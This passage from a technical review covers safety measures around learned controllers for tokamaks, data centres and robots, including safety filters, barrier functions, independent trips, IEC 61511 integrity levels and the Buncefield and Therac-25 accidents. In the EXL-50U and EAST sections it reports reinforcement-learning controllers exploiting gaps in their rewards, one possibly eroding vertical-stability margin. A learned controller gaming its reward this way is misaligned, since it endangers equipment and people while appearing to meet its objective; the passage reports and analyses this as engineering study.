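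Before the learned controller came into use, all but one of the session's shots disrupted. Only two did afterwards. One was the *k* = 0.2 shot, and in the other the machine lost control of the plasma current for a reason unrelated to the AI. This is a big improvement, but the team did not alternate the controllers as Luo and colleagues did in their buildings, and they describe only four of the AI-controlled shots individually. The low tearability in the successful shots is weaker evidence than the absence of an actual tearing instability, because the tearability values come from the kind of model that trained the controller.

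### Magnetic control on DIII-D and EXL-50U

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) applied the TCV approach to magnetic control on DIII-D. Their network sent commands to the 18 shaping coils 4,000 times a second, replacing the usual shape controller and the software that infers the plasma's edge. It could take over in the middle of a shot, so the team tested it at the end of other researchers' shots without affecting their experiments.

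For the first test, the team left DIII-D's separate vertical control loop running. The next test extended the network's control from 0.5 to 3 seconds, and the team switched the vertical loop off partway through without changing control quality. However, the heating was stronger than in the shot used for training, and the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall while its centre stayed on target. Newer networks, trained with a different treatment of pressure, kept the shape within 1.5 centimetres and the centre within 1 centimetre. Over 11 shots, the X-point was still typically about 4 centimetres off vertically.

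Subbotin and colleagues point out that the range of plasmas used in training also defines where the controller should work. A power plant could treat anything outside that range as a failure and activate machine protection. This makes sensible use of a limitation, but it requires a separate system to detect when the plasma has left the range.

Two teams have worked on EXL-50U, and their hardware results are less clean than their simulation results. *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to control the plasma's current and position. It used a simple linear model that treats the plasma as a rigid conductor, so training took only 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics card. In simulation without added noise, the current stayed within 2 kiloamperes of its target and the radial position within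 5 millimetres.

On the tokamak, the network controlled a plasma for up to 650 milliseconds. During the steady part of that shot, its average current error was about 6 kiloamperes, similar to that of a conventional shot, but its largest error was 32 kiloamperes, compared with 19 in the conventional shot. It controlled radial position better, with an average offset of 5 millimetres compared with 16. A conventional PID loop handled vertical stability throughout because the network was too slow. The same network could not fully sustain plasmas with an X-point, whose physics the linear model leaves out.

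The network also used the coils in unexpected ways. It drove the currents close to zero in four coils that mainly shape the plasma, because the reward covered only the plasma's current and position. It also shifted work between the coils that control position, which Guo and colleagues warn may reduce the margin of vertical stability in high-performance plasmas. Here the optimization may have dangerously worsened a quantity that the reward left out, the opposite of what happened on TCV, though a separate PID loop was there to keep the plasma stable.

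Xing and colleagues used a learned neural-network controller for fast control of the plasma's vertical position. In their main simulated comparison, on a shot that the network had not trained on, the existing PID controller followed a moving target more accurately than the network. With an added term for accumulated error, the network was more accurate. On the real machine, the network controlled the vertical position in more than ten shots. In seven of these, the team compared 100 milliseconds under PID with the next 100 milliseconds under the network. Typical errors were 1 to 5 millimetres for both, but the network used less voltage in all seven. PID always came first, so changes in the plasma could explain some of the difference.

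In one shot, the team left the network in control, with its policy unchanged, while the plasma current ramped down. As the plasma changed, its vertical position drifted from the target and the oscillations grew. A test that stopped after the first 100 milliseconds could easily have missed this.

### Optimizing a shot before it happens

RL can also help to plan a shot instead of controlling it live. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) used it to design a sequence that shuts a plasma down while avoiding instability limits, in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*. Experiments on TCV showed statistically significant improvements, and one test raised the plasma current 20 percent above the baseline to see whether the predictions still held. People can inspect a planned trajectory before running it, which they can't do with the individual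 commands of a live network.

*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* applies reinforcement learning to the start of a shot, entirely in simulation. The controller takes a small plasma in EAST, a Chinese tokamak, raises its current and density, and forms two X-points. A conventional controller keeps the plasma vertically stable. In 1,024 test scenarios, the learned controller formed the intended configuration in 86 percent and held it to the end of the 1.2-second run in 58 percent. For target currents above 300 kiloamperes, it held the configuration to the end in 28 percent, though some of those targets may be physically impossible without extra heating.

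A controller could earn a good reward by holding the initial plasma and never attempting the transition, so the designers added a bonus for reaching the later phase. The controller then stretched the plasma much faster than the target schedule specified. The designers argue that this makes the transition smoother and more stable. They consider the control accurate enough for planning, but not directly applicable to real-time control.

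### PACMAN and its limits

Each earlier experiment needed its own connection to the machine. *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*, by Rothstein, Seo and colleagues, describes a second tearing controller for DIII-D, which combines learned predictions with a method for sharing equipment between several objectives. The Princeton group then built PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning), a common framework for such controllers.

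*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes five experiments on the DIII-D tokamak. All five used machine learning, but RL chose the commands in only one, where it set the heating power to follow a pressure target and build a heat barrier inside the plasma. In the second experiment, a system steered microwave beams to prevent tearing. The system in the third only predicted bursts of energy from the plasma's edge and passed its warnings to another program. The fourth system adjusted beam power to control waves driven by fast particles, and the fifth used MPC to control the density and rotation profiles.

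In the tearing system, a learned prediction feeds a simple written rule. When the predicted probability of tearing rises above 10 percent, one microwave source stops its normal job and aims at the place where tearing would start. At 20 percent a second source joins it, and so on. Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) reports that in one experiment the model predicted the instability about 200 milliseconds ahead. Steering the beams takes roughly 100 milliseconds to affect the plasma, so a conventional controller that reacts only once tearing has started is already late.

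PACMAN's safety limits apply at several points in each cycle, which typically takes about 20 milliseconds:

1. The input stage checks the sensor data. For example, it tests whether the software that infers the plasma's shape reached a solution, whether a temperature profile is above zero and whether a reading is too old.
2. If an essential input has an error, the models and controllers that need it do not run in that cycle.
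3. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same equipment, PACMAN sends neither and informs the operators.
4. Final clamps keep commands between set minimums and maximums. They cover gas-valve voltages, beam power and microwave power, and further limits apply to mirror angles and the currents in the coils that adjust the field in three dimensions.
5. Lower-level programs have many of the same limits and can reject a request for beam power.

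Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues write that the clamps guarantee that no bad command will reach the equipment. This is true only if "bad" means outside the permitted range. As the *k* = 0.2 shot showed, a command within the range can still precede a disruption, and the range can interfere with control.

Under the rules for both errors and conflicts, PACMAN sends no command. The paper acknowledges that inaction can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action, since an instability can continue to develop before the sensors recover. A future version could instead start a planned shutdown of the plasma. PACMAN also runs too slowly to control sudden vertical movements of the plasma, so other controllers must handle them.

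### What stayed outside the learned controllers

| Work | Learned part commanded | Handled outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Degrave and colleagues, TCV | 19 coil voltages | Plasma formation, early control, preset handover |
| Seo and colleagues, DIII-D | Total beam power and upper triangularity | Coil currents, individual beams, lower bound on beam power, planned end of the high-current phase |
| Subbotin and colleagues, DIII-D | 18 shaping coils | First part of the shot, heating, optional vertical loop |
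| Guo and colleagues, EXL-50U | Central solenoid and ten other coils | Early control, fast vertical stability |
| Xing and colleagues, EXL-50U | Fast vertical coils | All other control, and vertical control outside the test window |
| Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, DIII-D | Mainly heating and gas, depending on the experiment | Input checks, clamps, lower-level control, fast vertical stability |

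Power supplies impose a limit of their own. On EXL-50U, for instance, software maps the network's output to the supply's voltage range, so the network cannot request more than the maximum. This is an action constraint. The current in a coil is different, because it builds up over time:

$$V=L\,\frac{dI}{dt}+RI$$

Here *V* is the voltage, *I* the current, *L* the coil's inductance and *R* its resistance. The equation omits the effects of the plasma and the other coils. A permitted voltage can produce an excessive current if applied for long enough, so enforcing a limit on coil current requires either a reliable prediction or a separate device that intervenes. Guo and colleagues say that their network provides no hard guarantees on the coils or the plasma's operating limits, and that the machine needs a fallback PID controller and an interlock.

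None of the papers reports how often machine protection acted while a network was in control. This matters less on machines that can tolerate a disruption, but it leaves a large gap in the evidence for bigger machines.

People made their decisions before each shot. On EXL-50U, they chose between PID and the learned controller, and the choice stayed fixed during the main phase. On TCV, they set the handover time in advance. At DIII-D, researchers ask physics operators to run their experiments, and an operator can tell them that a planned plasma can't be achieved. Staff can also use PACMAN's record of sensor errors to identify what to fix before the next shot. A pause between shots, such as TCV's 15 minutes, gives people time to review a result, which they can't do during a shot.

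### Counting exposure in seconds

The seven scored windows under the learned vertical controller on EXL-50U add up to 0.7 seconds of plasma, and the DIII-D magnetic controller's long test lasted 3 seconds. Both are far shorter than the 2,000-hour Chinese data-centre trial, but duration is a misleading measure for some risks. The TCV network sends 10,000 commands in one second, as many as BCOOLER sends in about 35 days. Even tests this short are also long enough for a vertical instability with a growth rate of 1,400 per second to expose a bad controller.

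The short exposure makes slow or rare faults hard to detect. If a dangerous sensor fault occurs on average once in 100 hours of plasma, a hundred shots of 3 seconds each would have about a 1 in 1,200 chance of including it. A sensor that drifts over weeks would barely change during any one shot, though repeated tests over a long campaign might reveal the drift.

Under the ITER plan described by Seo and colleagues, fusion power would last more than 300 seconds in a single shot. That is about 100 times as long as the DIII-D magnetic control test, and ITER can tolerate very few disruptions.

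## Filters that correct an unsafe action

PACMAN's clamps keep every command to the DIII-D tokamak within a fixed range, whatever the plasma's state. But a command that is harmless in one state can be dangerous in another, so a safety filter checks each proposed command against the plant's current state. It uses a model to test whether the plant could still stay within its limits after carrying out the command. If it could, the filter passes the command unchanged. Otherwise, the filter changes the command as little as possible or hands control to a backup.

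The smallest possible change is a projection:

$$u^{*}=\arg\min_{u\,\in\,U_{\text{safe}}(x)}\ \|u-u_{\text{prop}}\|^{2}$$

Here *x* is the state of the plant, *u*<sub>prop</sub> is the proposed command, *U*<sub>safe</sub>(*x*) is the set of commands that the filter accepts in that state, and *u*\* is the command that reaches the equipment. If the proposal is already in the set, the distance is zero and the filter leaves the command unchanged. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most filters are all-or-nothing and intervene only once the safety margin falls below a threshold.

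BCOOLER similarly removes risky candidates, but it does so inside the optimizer and relies on the optimizer's predictions. A separate filter needs only the proposed command, so engineers can put it behind any controller, including one that nobody fully understands.

### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose a tank has a cross-section of 1 square metre, so each litre raises the level by 1 mm. The level must never pass 3,000 mm, and in the worst case nothing flows out. The valve can change the inflow by at most 1 litre per second every second. An optimizer that scores higher for more inflow sends a new command every ten seconds.

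From a flow of *q* litres per second, the valve takes *q* seconds to close and lets in another *q*²/2 litres on the way. A level *h* therefore leaves enough room only if

$$h+\frac{q^{2}}{2}\le 3000$$

At a level of 2,580 mm and a flow of 24 litres per second, the left side is 2,868, so the tank is safe. The optimizer proposes keeping the flow unchanged. Ten seconds later the level would be 2,820 mm, which is still under the limit. But even if the valve began closing then, the level would rise another 288 mm and peak at 3,108 mm.

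The filter looks for the highest new flow *v* that leaves room to close the valve. If the flow changes evenly over the ten seconds, the condition is

$$2580+10\cdot\frac{24+v}{2}+\frac{v^{2}}{2}\le 3000$$

A flow of 20 gives 2,580 + 220 + 200 = 3,000 mm, so the filter cuts the command from 24 to 20. If the optimizer keeps proposing 24, the filter's next commands are 10 and 0. The level rises through 2,800 and 2,950 mm and stops at 3,000 mm.

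The states that satisfy the first inequality form what control engineers call a control invariant set, meaning that from every state in the set, some command keeps the plant in it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that a filter needs such a set because some states are within every limit but lead to a violation that no later command can prevent. The tank is in such a state at 2,820 mm with 24 litres per second flowing in.

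### Four designs

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers trust. A switching rule hands control to the simple controller while it can still keep the plant safe. For the tank, the backup could close the valve at full speed, reducing the flow from 24 to 14 in ten seconds, a much bigger cut than the projection made. But engineers have to verify only the backup and the switching rule, however complicated the main controller is.

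Data-centre cooling has an obvious backup. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017) points out that an operator can set the fans and water flow very high, which is expensive but keeps the air cool enough unless something major has broken. Google's system and BCOOLER also have a backup, a return to conventional rules, but they switch to it after a violation has already happened. Model predictive shielding, a related method, avoids this delay by simulating the backup in advance. As Schoellig and colleagues describe it, the filter passes a command only if the backup could still keep the plant safe afterwards.

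Cooling also helped to motivate a learned filter. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, added what they call a safety layer to the end of a controller's neural network. A second, small network learns how strongly each part of the command affects a constrained reading *y*, such as a temperature, over one time step:

$$y_{\text{next}}\approx y+g(x)^{\top}u$$

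The correction then takes a few lines of code:

$$u^{*}=u_{\text{prop}}-\lambda\,g,\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{y+g^{\top}u_{\text{prop}}-y_{\max}}{g^{\top}g}\right)$$

If the predicted reading is within its limit, *λ* is zero. Otherwise the formula moves the command just far enough to bring the prediction back to the limit. Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. The layer prevented every violation in ten training runs of each task, while penalizing the controller for going near the walls did not prevent them all.

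The formula assumes that at most one limit needs correcting at a time. If two do, correcting the temperature may break the pressure limit. The formula also covers only one step ahead. In the tank, a one-step test would pass the command of 24 because the predicted level of 2,820 is below 3,000, but by the next step it would be too late to correct it. Dalal and colleagues dealt with inertia by giving the layer a tighter limit than the real one, so that it began correcting early.

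A control barrier function builds the looking ahead into a single number, *b*(*x*), which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the tank, *b* = 3000 − *h* − *q*²/2. At each step the filter accepts only commands that satisfy

$$b(x_{k+1})-b(x_k)\ge-\alpha\big(b(x_k)\big)$$

The function *α* sets how quickly the plant may use up its margin. In the simplest case it multiplies *b* by a constant *γ* between 0 and 1. With *γ* = 1 the plant may use all of the tank's 132 mm margin in one step, and the filter sets the flow to 20 litres per second, as before. With *γ* = 0.5 the plant must keep at least 66 mm after that step, so the filter cuts the flow to 17.2 litres per second.

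Checking this inequality takes little computation, but finding a suitable *b* is hard for most nonlinear plants. Another method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, can compute nearly the largest possible safe set, but Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The method is therefore practical for a tank with two state variables but not for a refinery.

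Predictive safety filters avoid computing the set in advance. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, adapted MPC for this purpose. At each step their filter looks for a plan that starts as close as possible to the proposed command and ends somewhere known to be safe:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|u_0-u_{\text{prop}}\|^{2}$$

$$x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\qquad x_i\in X,\qquad u_i\in U,\qquad x_N\in S_f$$

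Here *f* is the model, *X* and *U* contain the permitted states and commands, and *S<sub>f</sub>* is a small safe set. For the tank, *S<sub>f</sub>* could contain the states where the valve is closed and the level is at most 3,000 mm. With three steps, the filter finds the plan 20, 10, 0 and sends the first command, 20. With two steps, it would find no plan because the valve needs 24 seconds to close.

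If the filter cannot find a new plan, it follows the rest of the last one, which still leads to the safe set if the model is right. In this design, the filter keeps renewing the backup plan while the controller runs.

### What the guarantees assume

The filter stopped the tank level at exactly 3,000 mm because all its assumptions were true. In each row below, one assumption is false, but the filter still cuts the flow to 20 and then closes the valve as fast as it can.

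| Assumption | What is wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model is correct | Pipes inside the tank take up 10 percent of its area | Level peaks at 3,047 mm |
| Disturbances are bounded | An unmetered pipe adds 2 litres per second | Level reaches 3,060 mm after 30 seconds and keeps rising |
| The sensor works | The gauge reads 50 mm low | Level peaks at 3,050 mm |
| The actuator is strong enough | The valve closes at four-fifths of its rated speed | Level peaks at 3,050 mm |
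| There is a safe state | Closing the valve fills a tank upstream | This tank stops at 3,000 mm and the other one overflows |

A margin helps with some of these faults. If the filter used a limit of 2,900 mm, the level would stay below 3,000 mm despite the pipes, the faulty gauge or the slow valve. The unmetered inflow would still eventually fill the tank, whatever the margin.

Wabersich and Zeilinger use a margin that grows along the plan, because prediction errors add up. In their simulation of a swinging pendulum, the limits at the end of a 20-step plan were about 38 percent tighter than at the start. They prove that the system stays safe with a chosen probability if the model's error is small enough and the filter can find a safe plan at the start. In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warn that even minor departures from the assumptions can make a predictive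 filter fail. They add a second calculation with soft limits, which always has a solution and steers the plant back towards states where the original filter works.

A safety filter can fail if it rests on a false assumption. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) simulated controlling the acceleration of an object that had to stay within a short interval, although the reward favoured leaving it. One barrier filter ignored the limit on acceleration, as if the object could stop instantly. It kept 99.95 percent of runs safe at a cautious setting, but none at a more permissive one. A filter with the correct barrier kept every run safe.

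Engineers may run a filter on real equipment knowing that one of its assumptions is false. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) put a predictive filter on a small Crazyflie drone. The filter needs an upper bound on the model's error. The largest error they measured was 0.127, but because there were many outliers, they used 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations. They also softened the limits so that the filter could always find an answer. Both choices are reasonable for a small drone flying a figure of eight in a laboratory, but the mathematical guarantee did not strictly cover those flights as a result.

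When no safe command exists, the projection has no solution. *FAITH* trains a neural network filter to choose the command with the least predicted harm in that case. When the team pushed a simulated humanoid robot hard towards an area representing a person, the robot let itself fall the other way. A real robot did the same in demonstrations, but the team collected no safety statistics on hardware.

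### What filters cost and how often they act

Adding a filter to a finished controller usually reduces its performance somewhat. In simulation, a drone could earn up to one point per time step for staying on its path, for a maximum of 250. A controller trained without the filter scored 222 on its own and 200 with the filter added, while one trained with the filter scored 214 with it.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew each controller five times on the real drone with the filter running. The best controller trained with the filter scored 20 percent higher than one trained with no safety measures. But a controller that was only penalized for violations during training came within 1.5 percent of that score.

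For the simulated humanoid, the filter's setting affected how much the task score fell. Without a filter, the robot stayed out of protected areas in 80.4 percent of 4,096 walks near them. A barrier filter raised this to 99.95 percent but lowered the task score by 10 percent. With a looser setting, the same filter kept 99.7 percent of walks safe and lowered the score by only 3 percent. The *FAITH* controller, which was trained together with its filter, also lost about 3 percent but was as safe as the robot with the stricter setting.

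*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller can still achieve the best safe performance when a valid filter corrects its actions. In the paper's simulations, a valid filter prevented every safety violation, while an approximate one allowed some.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, tested a learned filter on a four-legged robot playing against people in a game where an attacker tries to get past a defender. The robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. With the filter used in both training and play, it avoided all three in 8 of 10 rounds as attacker and 9 of 10 as defender. The best attacker without a filter did so in 6 of 10. But the controllers also differed, so the trials can't show how much the filter contributed, and a failure rate of 3 rounds in 20 would be unacceptable on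 a chemical reactor.

In the simulated version of the game, Wu and colleagues tested the filter separately from training by adding it to controllers trained without it, with mixed results. In the symmetric game, one controller's share of safe rounds rose from 69 to 91.5 percent. In the attacker-defender game, another controller became no safer, and its win rate fell from 68 to 46 percent.

None of these hardware papers reports how often the filter intervened, but the humanoid's simulated results allow a minimum estimate. If about 20 percent of walks fail without the filter and almost none fail with it, the filter must have intervened in at least roughly one walk in five. The true share is probably higher, since some of its corrections would have been unnecessary.

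The intervention rate also depends on the controller and the model. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's simulated pendulum, the filter intervened less often over eight attempts as the model improved. A low rate can therefore reflect a better model, but a filter with an overoptimistic model would also rarely intervene.

Some teams check a whole controller before it runs instead of checking each command, which lets them reject a bad controller but not correct a bad command during operation. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested learned cooling controllers in a detailed simulation of a real data centre, and experts reviewed them before use. The controllers saved up to 4.09 percent of energy without breaking the service agreement.

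### How a filter changes the credit

A humanoid robot stayed safe in 99.95 percent of walks with a safety filter, but failed in a fifth of them when the same walking controller ran without it. Anyone who saw only the filtered results would think the controller was excellent. When the robot was also pushed at the start, the controller alone stayed safe in only 21.5 percent of runs, and the filter raised this to 84.5 percent.

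A hidden weakness may still show up as poor performance. In the symmetric robot game, the filter made the older controllers safer but barely changed how often they won. According to Wu and colleagues, these controllers kept proposing unsafe moves, which the filter kept interrupting. On the drone, such a conflict can appear as chattering, in which the controller repeatedly pushes towards a limit and the filter pushes back. A slow cooling plant might show no such sign.

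Training with the filter reduces the conflict but can make the controller depend on the filter. One of the simulated drone controllers scored 213 with its filter and 11 without. The filter had corrected its unsafe commands during training, so training did little to teach the controller to avoid them. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues penalized each correction 100 times more heavily, the average score was 211 with or without the filter, but that controller still broke limits without it.

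Some robotics teams deliberately remove the filter after training. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid with a barrier filter and a penalty for needing it. The real robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. This saves computation on the robot but gives up the safety guarantee. *HULK* (2026), a humanoid project that does the same, acknowledges this loss.

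In an industrial plant that keeps its filter, the controller's dependence on it does no harm while the filter works. But a long clean record is poor evidence for loosening the filter, because the controller may never have learned what to do near the real limits. If the filter fails, the plant is left with a controller that was safe only because of the filter, so plants also need protection that works without either, such as hard-wired trips.

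## Shutdown systems that act independently of the controller

Safety filters correct a controller's commands, but they need a model of the plant and often use the same sensors as the controller. Plants where an accident could kill people also have equipment that responds to the state of the process, regardless of what the controller commands.

### How a trip works

Suppose a reactor vessel can safely hold 12 bar, and its optimizer runs it at about 8 bar because higher pressure yields more product. An alarm sounds at 9 bar. At 10 bar, the safety instrumented system shuts off the feed. It uses its own pressure sensor, a logic unit that compares the reading with 10 bar, and a valve in the feed pipe. Engineers often use electric power or compressed air to hold such a valve open against a spring, so the spring closes it if the supply fails.

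If the pressure keeps rising, a relief valve opens at 11 bar and lets gas out to a flare. A spring holds the valve shut until the pressure in the vessel overcomes it, so the valve needs no sensor, software or power. Interlocks act earlier; on a furnace, for instance, one may keep the fuel valve shut until a fan has blown out any leftover gas.

The trip acts the same way whether a poor optimizer, a stuck valve or an operator's mistake raised the pressure. But it protects only against dangers that engineers have anticipated. False trips also stop production and force a restart, which has its own hazards.

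IEC 61511 is the main international standard for these systems in the process industries. Its 2003 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces unchanged, normally requires a plant to stay in its safe state after a trip until someone resets the system. It also normally requires a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that works without the logic unit. A newer edition has replaced it, but the basic approach is the same.

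### Why engineers keep it separate

The standard lets the ordinary control system and the shutdown system exchange information. But unless the control system meets the safety standard, it must be separate enough that it cannot compromise the shutdown system. Any hardware or software that could interfere with a safety function counts as part of the safety system and must meet the same requirements.

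Separating the trip from the controller keeps one fault from disabling both. It also lets engineers change the controller as often as they like without weakening the evidence that the trip works, which matters more for learned controllers. Luo and colleagues retrained BCOOLER's networks every day. If such networks could affect a safety function in a chemical plant, engineers would have to treat every new version as a change to the safety system. Even with a separate trip, they would need to find out whether each new version makes the trip act more often.

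### How much credit each part gets

IEC 61511 grades each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that acts only on demand, the level corresponds to a range for the probability of failure on demand (PFD):

| Level | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
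| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the PFD. Process plants rarely use SIL 4, and under the standard, designers should avoid it where they reasonably can, because that level of performance is hard to achieve and maintain.

For a simple trip, much of the PFD comes from faults that nobody notices until a test or a demand. If hidden faults occur at a rate of *λ* per year and staff test the trip every *T* years, each fault lasts for half a test interval on average, so

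$$\text{PFD}\approx\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

With one hidden fault per 100 years and a yearly test, the PFD is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range.

A company can credit an ordinary control system with much less risk reduction. When the system's dangerous failures place demands on the protection, the company may not assume a failure rate below 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour, or about 0.09 per year. If it counts the control system as a protection layer, it must use a risk reduction factor below 10, which means a PFD above 0.1. To claim more, it must design the system to the safety standard.

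The newer edition also has the ceiling of 10, according to the safety consultancy Kenexis. Kenexis adds that at most two such layers can count in one accident scenario, and that a standby controller is not real redundancy. A standby that runs the same program would presumably make the same mistake.

These rules prevent a company from using a controller's good record to justify a weaker shutdown system, even if that controller performs better than the rules assume. An optimizer that had run for five years without causing a demand on the shutdown system would get no more credit than an ordinary controller.

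### Multiplying the layers

Engineers combine these numbers in a layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA):

$$f_{\text{accident}}=f_{\text{demand}}\times\text{PFD}_1\times\text{PFD}_2\times\dots\times\text{PFD}_n$$

They then compare the result with a target frequency, as the UK's Health and Safety Laboratory explains in its slides (HSL, 2016). If the result exceeds the target, the plant needs another layer or a better version of an existing one.

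Suppose the reactor vessel has 0.1 demands a year, about the lowest rate that the standard lets a company assume for failures of an ordinary controller. The operator fails to respond to the alarm in time with a probability of 0.1, the trip has a PFD of 0.005 and the relief valve has a PFD of 0.01. The accident frequency is

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.005\times0.01=0.0000005$$

or 5 in 10 million a year. If a new optimizer causes ten times as many demands, the frequency rises tenfold, to 5 in a million. A trip that was ten times as reliable would bring it back down.

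The accident rate is therefore the product of how often the optimizer creates a demand and how likely the envelope is to fail, so neither contributes a fixed percentage of the safety. The worse optimizer would barely show in the accident record, since the chance of an accident over 50 years would rise from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 4,000. It would be easier to detect from the demands, which would come every year instead of every ten years, and from the trip, which would have to act about once every ten years instead of once a century.

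The multiplication overestimates missed demands when demands are frequent. If ten demands a year reached the trip, the formula would give 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 missed demands a year. But the trip breaks only 0.01 times a year, so if staff repair it after the first missed demand, it can't miss more than 0.01 demands a year. The standard has a second scale, in dangerous failures per hour, for safety functions that work continuously.

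The inputs are also rough. A table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) uses 0.01 as a screening value for relief valves, but lists values from 0.1 to 0.00001 in the literature and industry. Across that range, the result for the reactor varies from 5 in a million to 5 in 10 billion. The table's values are for valves that are suitably designed, inspected and maintained.

### When layers fail together

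Multiplying the PFDs is correct only if the layers fail independently, and three ordinary problems can break this assumption or change the numbers.

| Reactor vessel | Accidents per year | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.0000005 | 1 |
| Trip tested every five years | 0.0000025 | 5 times |
| 5% of trip failures also disable the relief valve | 0.000003 | 6 times |
| Ten times as many demands | 0.000005 | 10 times |
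| Controller, alarm and trip share a sensor | 0.0002 | 400 times |

Testing the trip every five years instead of every year raises its PFD from 0.005 to 0.025. A plant that puts off maintenance on one layer probably puts it off on others too, although less frequent testing does not itself make the layers dependent.

In the third row, the trip and the relief valve could both fail from the same cause. Sticky material might plug both the valve and the pipe leading to the trip's pressure sensor, which the standard specifically tells engineers to consider. If 5 percent of trip failures come from such a shared cause, that cause alone makes both layers fail together with a probability of 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025, five times the 0.00005 found by multiplying the two PFDs. Separate failures that happen to coincide add a little more.

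The last row is for a hypothetical shared sensor that starts to read far too low once every 50 years. The optimizer then raises the true pressure to bring the reading back to its target, as an MPC controller does with a biased analyser. The alarm and the trip use the same reading, so neither reacts, and only the relief valve can still prevent an accident. The accident frequency is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a year, which is 40 times the frequency with the bad optimizer and separate sensors.

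IEC 61511 allows such sharing only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. HSL lists independence between layers as a rule of LOPA. But engineers have to find the dependence before they can apply these rules, and some of it arises years later from how people run and maintain the plant.

### Buncefield

The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official report by HSE and the Environment Agency, explains how neither protection against overfilling a petrol tank worked one night at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. The tank had a level gauge with three alarms and, above these, an independent switch that should have closed the incoming pipeline valves.

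At 3:05 a.m. on 11 December 2005, the gauge stuck while the tank was filling. All three alarms depended on the gauge, so none sounded. The independent switch did not work either, because it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position and the installers had left the padlock off. They apparently thought it only prevented tampering.

Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5:37. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded shortly after 6 a.m. The spark probably came from the firewater pump, which started when someone raised the alarm. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, perhaps because it was early on a Sunday. The fire lasted five days. Courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

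The switch did not depend on the gauge, but the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about 50 times a year. Not every stuck gauge leads to an overflow, but a company that had assumed one gauge failure every ten years would have underestimated the rate by a factor of about 500. Another busy petrol tank had operated without a working switch for at least nine months. Averaged over three years, that switch's probability of failure on demand (PFD) would have been at least 0.25, even if it had worked perfectly the rest of the time.

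The Competent Authority points out that because the gauge was unreliable and the switch was often inoperable, the depot depended more on each to make up for the other. Having each as a backup could have made repairing the other seem less urgent.

Plants can run into trouble near a limit without an optimizer, as the depot did. Its staff were under pressure to operate close to the limits. Fuel throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, and storage space was short. Supervisors sometimes let tanks fill past the "high" alarm and occasionally past the "high-high" alarm.

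### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had left out protections that the earlier Therac-20 had. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what went wrong.

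The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and a turntable had to be in the right position for each. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks helped prevent unsafe operation. In the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for these functions and did not duplicate all of the hardware.

In two accidents in Tyler, Texas, the operator entered the treatment settings, then went back and finished changing them within about eight seconds. The software was still setting the magnets and did not detect the change. The turntable moved to the position for the new treatment, but other machine settings stayed as they were for the old one.

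The Therac-20's software contained the same error, but the machine's hardware interlocks kept it from injuring anyone, and nobody recognized the error until after the Therac-25 accidents. Because of the interlocks, the Therac-20's injury record made the software look safer than it was. Operators could make the same mistake when they move an optimizer from a plant with strong protection to one with less.

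AECL's 1983 safety analysis gave a probability of 1 in 100 billion for the computer selecting the wrong energy. It did not justify this number and seems to have considered only hardware failures, which left out the most important source of risk. After a suspected overdose in Yakima, Washington, AECL told the hospital that an overdose was impossible.

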